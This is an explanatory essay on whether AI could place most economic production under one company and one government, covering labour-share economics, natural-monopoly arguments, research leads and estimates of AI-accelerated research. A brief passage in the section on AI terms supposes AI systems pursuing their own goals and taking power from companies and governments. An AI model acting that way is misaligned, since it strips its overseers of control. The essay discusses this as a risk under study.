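# Concentration of economic power in one AI company and one government, and whether it would be a dystopia

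## The claim and the terms it uses

Some writers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could put most of an economy's productive capacity, meaning its ability to produce goods and services, under the control of one company or very few companies. In the fullest version of the idea, machines do most of the work that people now do for pay, one company runs the machines, and one government has authority over that company and decides who else may build them.

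People have long feared monopolies and overly powerful states, but AI adds the prospect that whoever holds such a position would need few other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's (2025) profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Leaders of projects that large have to persuade their workers that the project is at least acceptable, which a leader with an AI workforce might not have to do.

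Different writers defend different parts of this picture, and few of them would sign up to all of it. Taken apart, it rests on five premises:

1. AI comes to do most productive work.
2. One company, or very few, controls that AI.
3. One government has authority over the company and outweighs other governments.
4. Newcomers need permission to enter the market.
5. The situation lasts.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe the arrangement, in which one AI company dominates, one government has authority over it, and competitors can enter the market only with permission. Premise 1 is the reason this matters, since a monopoly over AI would be an ordinary problem for competition regulators if AI did little of the economy's work. Premise 5 makes the arrangement permanent rather than temporary. Any one of the five could be false while the others are true. For example, AI might do nearly all work but come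 from hundreds of suppliers, or one company might dominate for three years and then lose its customers to a rival.

Some of the wording is ambiguous in ways that matter. "Very few" could mean two companies that compete hard or three that divide the market between them. Premise 3 combines two separate conditions, because a government can have full authority over a company at home and still be one power among several abroad. The permission in premise 4 could come from a government office, or from the dominant company itself if newcomers depend on it for computers or models. People who worry about concentrated power also differ in what they fear. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the profile, warns readers not to take the profile for a consensus view. It says that some of those concerned have in mind one ruler or a handful, while others have in mind hundreds or thousands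 of people with unchecked power. It adds that some fear deliberate seizures of power and others fear economic incentives that nobody planned.

Accepting all five premises leaves two questions open. The first is whether the result would be a surveillance state, which routinely monitors the whole population in order to control it. The second is whether it would be a dystopia, roughly a society bad enough that people ought to go to great lengths to avoid it. The LessWrong forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* barely separates the two when it warns of states "unaccountable to their citizenry" and more totalitarian than any before them. But answering yes to one question does not settle the other. Rulers who could never be removed might see little point in watching their subjects or silencing critics, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raises but does not find very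 convincing. Those subjects would still have no say in how they lived. Conversely, a reader who judges societies by health and comfort might not call a closely watched society a dystopia if its people were rich and healthy.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its answers. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. Many developers keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. This difference matters for premise 2 because a company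 can cut off a customer's access to a private model but cannot take back parameters that thousands of people have already copied.

An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps. It can search files, write and run software, send messages, check the results and choose what to do next. Agents are the form of AI most like a worker, and "AI labour" means the work they do for whoever pays for them.

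Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, measured in arithmetic operations. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every running copy occupies chips, so compute limits the supply of AI labour much as the number of available people limits the supply of human labour. Other things being equal, a company with twice the compute can run about twice as many agents at once.

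An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that could follow once AI does the research that improves AI, because each better system would do better research. According to an 80,000 Hours profile, the first developer to automate this research might pull away from everyone else. Competitors could start explosions of their own, so the lead would last only if they began far enough behind or if the leader's first jump was large enough. The profile also says there may be no explosion, or one that fizzles out and lets competitors catch up.

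A large explosion inside one company would make premise 1 more likely, because the resulting systems could do more kinds of work, and premise 2 more likely, because that company would have them first. It would also strengthen whichever government had authority over the company. Without an explosion, each of these steps needs more independent support.

The claim also assumes that AI does what the people in charge of it want. Researchers call the problem of ensuring this "alignment", and it remains unsolved. AI systems that pursued their own goals could take power from both the company and the government, which is a different danger with its own literature. 80,000 Hours concedes that the two dangers are not cleanly separate, since many scenarios would involve some power passing to people and some to machines.

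### Power, and three kinds of it

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs borrow from this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a July 2026 post, but define power slightly more widely, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. This definition doesn't require resistance, so a company whose customers have nowhere else to go has power over them even if they never resist.

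Three kinds of power run through the argument, and people often slide from one to another.

Economic power is command over resources, meaning the ability to decide what gets built, whom to hire and where the money goes. Walmart, whose yearly revenue 80,000 Hours puts at about $680 billion, has so much of it that it can make a supplier succeed or fail by stocking or dropping its goods.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to a competitor. Walmart has less of it than its size suggests, because a shopper who dislikes its prices can usually drive to another supermarket. The chip designer Nvidia is a better example. Its chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That share is evidence of market power but doesn't prove it, because much depends on how quickly buyers could switch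 if Nvidia charged more. Stead and Hobbs also report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Political power is the ability to make and enforce rules that bind other people. For example, an official can block a merger even when the companies involved have far more money than the official's agency.

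Each kind of power can help its holder gain the others, which is why premises 2 and 3 belong in one argument. But it is also possible to hold one kind without the others. A company that supplied nearly all of a country's AI could in principle remain as subject to its laws as any other business. Stead and Hobbs add military power and epistemic power, by which they mean control over facts and knowledge. Both matter mainly for what a government could do with the arrangement once it existed.

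Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The first part corresponds roughly to premises 1 to 4, and the third to premise 5. The second part has no counterpart because the five premises don't entail that most people lose their say, and anyone who wants to condemn the arrangement has to argue for that separately. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power does harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others. Political philosophers have long disputed whether power that nobody has yet used can already wrong the people under it, and much of the question about dystopia depends on the answer.

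### How far the world is from this

Economic power is widely spread, at least among countries and companies. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The figure for countries is now slightly out of date, since the United States, at about $32.6 trillion in 2026, produces a little over a quarter at market exchange rates. The figure for companies still holds. Walmart, one of the largest companies in the world by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output. Its actual share is smaller, because output counts only the value each business adds, while Walmart's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

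AI companies are far smaller on this measure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, a figure that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. "Annualised" means that someone has taken the revenue of a shorter period, perhaps a month or a quarter, and scaled it up to a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which period it uses. World output for 2026 comes to about $126.3 trillion in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the April forecast of the International Monetary Fund. The division is short:

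$50 billion ÷ $126,300 billion ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%

That is about one dollar in every 2,500. The World Bank's figure for 2025, $118.35 trillion in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), gives the same result to two decimal places. OpenAI would need about 25 times its present revenue to reach 1% of world output. Employers worldwide spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours, and OpenAI's revenue is about a thousandth of that.

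Revenue is an imperfect guide to premise 1, though. If an AI agent is paid one dollar for work that a person was paid a hundred to do, the work has moved to AI but the seller's revenue has grown by only one dollar. A company could in principle do a large share of an economy's work while collecting a small share of its income, provided that competition kept its prices low.

Stock market values look much more dramatic. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It closed that day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gives $1.8 trillion for that close on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts shares the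 company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. On a similarly broad count, the value had reached nearly $2.2 trillion by 3 December, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Apple, the most valuable company at the time of Anthropic's debut, was worth $5.1 trillion.

Anthropic's $2.2 trillion valuation is what buyers will pay today for a claim on all its future profits, whereas world output is what the world produces in one year. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.7%, but that is not Anthropic's share of the economy. As a rough conversion, investors who wanted a steady 4% a year from profits would need Anthropic to earn about $88 billion annually to justify the price, which is less than 0.1% of present world output. Share prices average over many possible futures, and this one may well include a small chance of something like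 premise 2, but investors could pay it without expecting anything close to that arrangement.

### A country with one main supplier

Suppose that in some country one firm supplies 80% of all AI labour. Several smaller suppliers provide the remaining 20%. A government licensing office decides who may train or sell advanced AI, and anyone who does so without a licence commits an offence. Every other business, from hospitals to haulage companies, rents its agents, mostly from the firm. (80,000 Hours tells a longer story of this type, in which the government gathers all American AI development into a body called Project Fortress.)

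The 80% is the firm's share of AI labour, so its share of all the country's work depends on premise 1. If AI does 5% of that work, the firm does 4% (0.8 × 5%), and the country has a competition problem in one industry. If AI does 90%, the firm does 72%, and hardly anything gets made or delivered without the firm.

How much the firm can charge depends on what alternatives its customers have. Suppose a bakery pays a bookkeeper $1,000 a month, and an agent able to do the same job costs the firm $50 a month to run. With many suppliers, competition would push the price down towards $50, and the bakery would keep most of the saving. If the firm had no competitors, it could charge $990, and the bakery would still save $10 a month by accepting. Smaller suppliers limit what the firm can charge. If one of them offers the same agent for $200 and can take on new customers, the firm cannot charge much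 more than $200. If that supplier has no spare compute, or cannot get a licence to expand, the limit rises back towards the bookkeeper's wage, and it may disappear altogether once there are no bookkeepers left to hire.

So the licensing office affects prices across the whole economy, though it doesn't set any. It can also legally revoke the firm's own licence. If it did, four-fifths of the country's AI labour, including any agents the office rents to read applications, would immediately stop until someone else could supply it.

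## Could AI do most of the economy's work?

The licensing office in that imaginary country matters to the whole economy only if AI does most of the country's work. One way to judge how close a country is to this is to count the tasks that machines do. Another is to measure the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Capital here means everything productive other than labour, including AI chips, robots, buildings and lorries.

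AI's share of the work can be very different from its share of the money. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $500. AI then becomes able to do nine of those hours for $1 each. The job now costs $59, and AI does 90% of the work, but the person still gets $50, or 85% of the money. If customers keep spending $500 in total, they can buy about eight and a half of these jobs, and people earn about $424 from them, compared with $500 before. Once AI can do the tenth hour as well, people earn almost nothing from this kind of job.

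### How machines change the labour share

Economists often describe how capital and labour combine with the CES production function. (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution".) A simple version is:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight of capital in production is a, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when workers become relatively expensive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) gives the example of firms that use 20% more equipment relative to labour when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, which is an elasticity of about 2.

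In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a machine's owner earns what one more machine would add. Applying this to the formula gives the ratio between the two kinds of income:

capital income ÷ labour income = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^ρ

In a country where the labour share is 60%, capital income is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67 times labour income. Capital per worker might rise 100-fold if the country filled up with data centres and robots.

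With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, so the ratio of capital income to labour income grows by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. Capital income becomes 6.67 times labour income, and the labour share falls to 1 ÷ 7.67, or about 13%. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of 100. Capital income falls to less than 1% of labour income, and the labour share rises to about 99%.

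The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where the labour share stays at 60%. The formula also gives output and wages, assuming that the number of workers and the weight a stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share afterwards | Output, compared with before | Wage, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
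| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.5% | 41 times | unchanged |

A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to mean falling wages. Workers earn more from 13% of the large economy than from 99% of the small one. Wages could still fall if AI not only added to the stock of machines but also took over tasks that only people could do before, which would change a.

### The case for near-complete replacement

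In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think AI will push the elasticity well above 1. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each new machine earned less and the workers who could use it earned more.

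Historical evidence suggests that capital does not easily replace labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that the two are not highly substitutable, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour was scarcer.

Trammell and Patel expect this to change once robots and computers can do all the work in production that now requires people. Machines could then build and run more machines without needing more workers. They would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%.

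Past estimates can't rule out full automation, because they are based on machines that needed operators. But Trammell and Patel offer little direct evidence that it will happen. They point to how valuable it would be, and to forecasters and AI developers who expect it soon. Its value gives companies a good reason to attempt it, but doesn't show that they will succeed. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when it will happen, and mainly aim to work out what would follow.

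Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but objects to the conclusion that it will reach 100%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. The second requires new machines to keep earning enough to satisfy savers, however many machines already exist. Albrecht suggests savers want perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete.

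Depreciation may be a serious obstacle for AI. Suppose a $10,000 chip loses a third of its value each year because better chips keep coming out. It has to earn about $3,700 a year to give its owner a 4% return, whereas $10,000 invested in a warehouse that loses 2% of its value a year has to earn only $600. The faster AI improves, the more a chip has to earn. Albrecht thinks capital accumulation could stop with capital's share of income at 60% or 70%.

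Even that would leave workers with 30% or 40% of income, far below the historical range. Premise 1 is that AI does most productive work, not all of it, so Albrecht's objection weakens Trammell and Patel's conclusion more than it weakens the premise.

### What could keep people necessary

The strongest reason to doubt premise 1 is that AI may remain unable to do some tasks, which would hold up the work that depends on them. Trammell and Patel accept that if important goods and services still depended on human labour, demand for workers would soar and the labour share could rise. Economists sometimes call this the Baumol effect.

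Tasks without a clear test of success are good candidates for the bottleneck. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They report that in one of their evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. However, developers would try to automate the bottleneck first, because the tenth hour now accounts for 85% of the job's cost.

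People may also prefer a human even where a machine does the job equally well. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, yet spectators still follow human champions. The same preference might protect some work in childcare, religion and live music. But labour's share of income would stay high only if people spent a large part of their income on work done by humans. And a country where machines grew the food and ran the power stations would depend heavily on AI even if most of its people were paid to look after and entertain one another.

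Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but their main argument is that the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as a problem to work on, asking how drug testing could become faster, and do not predict that it will be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier grouped AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The comparison with electricity suggests that adoption could be slow but eventually widespread, since factories took decades to reorganise around electricity and hardly any workplace now runs without it.

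Slow adoption would still matter for the rest of the argument, because it would give competitors and governments longer to react.

### What AI can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that people have actually done for money. The projects came mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and range from architecture and product design to game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

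In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in the July 2026 update, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a November upgrade improved the model's coding, reasoning and vision, so the best agents can probably do more now.

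The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months was very fast, though better models may not explain all of it. In the July tests, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each success would have cost about $930 (150 ÷ 0.161), while the freelancers' average price was $633. Agents may therefore cost more than people even for jobs they can do, at least for a while.

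An AI could get a perfect score and still be untested on much of the economy's work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They also made sure each brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the project, whereas employees often have to find out what the job is first.

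Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two newer versions, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

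An AI that earns two-thirds of the marks may save an employer much less than two-thirds of the wages, because someone still has to find out which third is wrong. But Epoch is a single employer that does unusual work, so we can't infer much from its results about a hospital or a building site.

### What has happened to jobs and output

So far, AI has had little visible effect on total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

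Young workers did much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

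Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. I think AI probably explains part of the gap, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

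Stable employment is weak evidence against premise 1. In the ten-hour job, people's total earnings held up well while AI took over nine-tenths of the work, so payroll records could look healthy until quite late in the process.

Output figures are even harder to interpret, because building AI and using it affect them in different ways. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used an economic model that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses, and estimated that the American boom in data centres had raised gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3%. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the effect was about 0.6%.

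The simulation covers spending on building AI but not what the AI then produces. Furman sees signs that AI is making workers more productive but calls them "debatable and not large".

American productivity growth has picked up, from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, measured as output per hour. These figures come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank that considers AI's part in the pickup unproven. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think it probably reflects factors that came before the spread of generative AI. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, is based mostly on analysis from June 2026. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, so national statistics from this period can't show what would happen if most firms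 used it for most things.

### Who would own the machines

AI could do nearly all the work in a country without concentrating wealth among a few people. Suppose the country's ten million adults each hold one share in a fund that owns every AI company, data centre and robot. Wages might be close to zero, but every adult would receive the same dividend.

Ownership is very unequal today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth were invested in the same fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on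 record, which is 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. Income could be even more unequal than that, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen unless governments impose a global tax on capital that falls most heavily on the richest. The rich would keep saving more than others, and they could invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Albrecht replies that while people still work for a living, taxing capital would lower their wages by leaving them with fewer machines to work with. A fund like the one above would avoid that problem, but someone would have to buy the shares or take them from their current owners.

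Wide share ownership would spread the income from AI, but it wouldn't determine how many companies supplied AI or necessarily give shareholders control over them. Millions of people could own the dominant AI company through their pensions and have no say in whom it supplied. It would also be possible for a few families to own hundreds of AI companies that competed fiercely for customers.

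## Would one company end up with the market?

The number of AI companies matters, no matter how many people own shares in them. Premise 2 allows for one company or very few, which would be very different markets. If three or four firms competed hard, the bakery in the imaginary country would pay little more for its agent than the agent cost to run, and it could switch firms if it fell out with one. If the firms quietly agreed not to compete, they could charge almost as much as a monopoly, though each would be tempted to undercut the others.

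Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A single firm scores 10,000 (100²), while four equal firms score 2,500 (4 × 25²). In the imaginary country, where one firm has 80%, the market would score 6,500 if four others had 5% each. American competition agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a highly concentrated market may not be close to a monopoly.

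Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of about 1,150 for AI models in July 2026, about what nine equal firms would produce. The largest provider had 19% of usage. The data came from OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers are probably more willing than most to shop around, and the index counts usage rather than revenue, so the whole market may well be more concentrated. The frontier is more concentrated, with roughly four firms by the count of Goldstein and Salib (2026) in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review.

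The market could shrink from four firms to one if training grew too expensive for the others, or if one company's research pulled too far ahead. AI might also remove the management problems that now stop companies from growing indefinitely.

### The cost of training

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

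C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however two firms divide the output between them. The usual cause is a high fixed cost, meaning one that a firm has to pay however little it sells. A second railway between two towns needs its own track, even if the first has room for more trains.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and customers buy 10 billion units of work in total, where a unit might be an hour of an agent's time. A single firm has to recover $1 of training cost per unit. If four firms each train their own model and split the market equally, each sells 2.5 billion units and has to recover $4 per unit.

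How much this matters depends on the cost of running the model. If running it costs $1 a unit, the total cost per unit is $2 for the single firm and $5 for each of the four firms, so the four would struggle to survive against it. If running it costs $50 a unit, the totals are $51 and $54, and a small difference in quality could outweigh the gap. Growing demand also helps the four firms. At 100 billion units, training adds 10 cents a unit for the single firm and 40 cents for each of the four.

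In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2024) expected costs like these to concentrate the market for the most capable models. The cost of training such models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. The most expensive model then known, Google DeepMind's Gemini, had cost about $630 million, and they thought a company could conceivably spend over $1 trillion on a single model before 2030. One model could also serve many industries, so its owner could spread the cost across uses as different as copy-editing and health advice. The leading companies had already secured scarce chips and data, and their customers might find switching inconvenient.

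They predicted two tiers, with a few well-funded companies holding some market power at the frontier and intense competition behind them. That describes today's market fairly well, but the companies at the top have changed places. In 2023, products built on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, which totaled only about $3 billion. Anthropic's best model ranked sixth of seven in the test scores that Vipra and Korinek compiled in February 2024. Less than three years later, investors valued Anthropic at nearly $2.2 trillion.

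Goldstein and Salib reply that training is expensive but costs little relative to demand. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with perhaps $5 billion in running costs and more than $10 billion in revenue, and conclude that the market has room for several firms. They also compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could.

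The factory is a poor comparison because a company can copy a trained model to a new data centre without training it again, while a newcomer has to pay for training as well as the data centre. AI may therefore still be a natural monopoly by the strict definition. In the example above, the four firms together spend $30 billion more on training than one firm would, however much they sell. Goldstein and Salib's figures are evidence only that this extra cost may be too small to drive any firm out.

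For several firms to survive, they would also have to recover their training costs. If their models were interchangeable, they would undercut one another until prices barely covered running costs, and firms that lost billions on every model would eventually give up. Vipra and Korinek saw OpenAI and Google competing in almost exactly this way in early 2024. But models differ in ways that customers care about. Goldstein and Salib suggest that one may be better at coding and another at mathematics, and that customers may happily pay for both.

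Imitators make a monopoly harder to keep. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind its cheaper method, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion to train today could be matched for $1.25 billion in two years.

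However, this makes it cheap to match an old model, while building the next one may keep getting more expensive. Only one firm could be left at the frontier, even with dozens of imitators a few months behind. That firm could charge monopoly prices only for work that the imitators' models could not do. The bakery would avoid those prices if a cheap model could keep its books, but a drug company that needed the best model available would have to pay them.

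Popularity could also protect a leading company if more users gave it more data to improve its model. Social networks grow in a similar way, because each new member makes the network more useful to the others. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI works like this. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on data from users.

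Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area that closed models could dominate, partly by learning directly from users' feedback. This feedback could be especially useful for open-ended work, where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. If so, the company with the most users would have an advantage that imitators could not buy.

Premise 2 could come true in its "very few" form even without a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profits to about 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Their combined revenue equals about 6% of world output, but their share of the work could be much larger, as in the ten-hour job. These companies would have little market power, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely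 powerful". A business that all four refused to serve would have to make do with an imitator's model.

### A lead in research

A company could also win the market by improving its models faster than anyone else. One way to measure its lead is by efficiency, meaning how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. Suppose that efficiency grows sixfold a year. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor then has an advantage of

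6^(3/12) ≈ 1.6

The competitor could make up for this with about 60% more chips, which would be expensive but possible.

Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster, and the competitor's AI reaches the same point three months later. During those three months, the leader makes thirty months' worth of progress:

6^(30/12) ≈ 88

To keep up, the competitor would need 88 times as many chips. Nobody could buy that many in a few months.

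The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If training costs halve every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, efficiency grows only about 2.8-fold a year, and the same lead is worth much less:

| Speed of the leader's research | Value of a three-month lead if efficiency normally grows sixfold a year | Value if it normally grows 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
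| Twice as fast | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 88 times | 13 times |

Even an 88-fold advantage might not last, because the competitor would catch up if the leader's progress stalled. The leader would have to use its lead to gain a more durable advantage, such as control of most new chips. It might also have to stop selling its best models, since a competitor could rent them to speed up its own research. Vipra and Korinek wrote in a footnote that a model able to improve itself without human input could "create a large monopoly".

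Research seems to be speeding up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

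The figure is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its competitors could use what it knows.

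Premise 2 depends on whether one company is accelerating more than the others, because a speed-up they all shared equally would leave none of them with the market. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Neither explanation would be clear evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead.

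At twice the normal speed, a three-month lead gives about a 2.4-fold advantage in efficiency, far below 88-fold. This comparison is rough because METR measured what the models can do, not how efficiently Anthropic trains them. But the speed may keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A tenfold speed-up is therefore hard to rule out, but a year or so of faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that one will happen.

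Open-weight models remain fairly close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate.

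Public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones when the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a nine-month gap amounts to about a 3.8-fold difference in efficiency, compared with 1.6-fold for a three-month gap.

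All these gaps are between released models. Anthropic also has unreleased models, so its lead over open-weight developers may be longer than it looks. But the leader's nearest competitor is probably another company with closed models, which may be only weeks behind.

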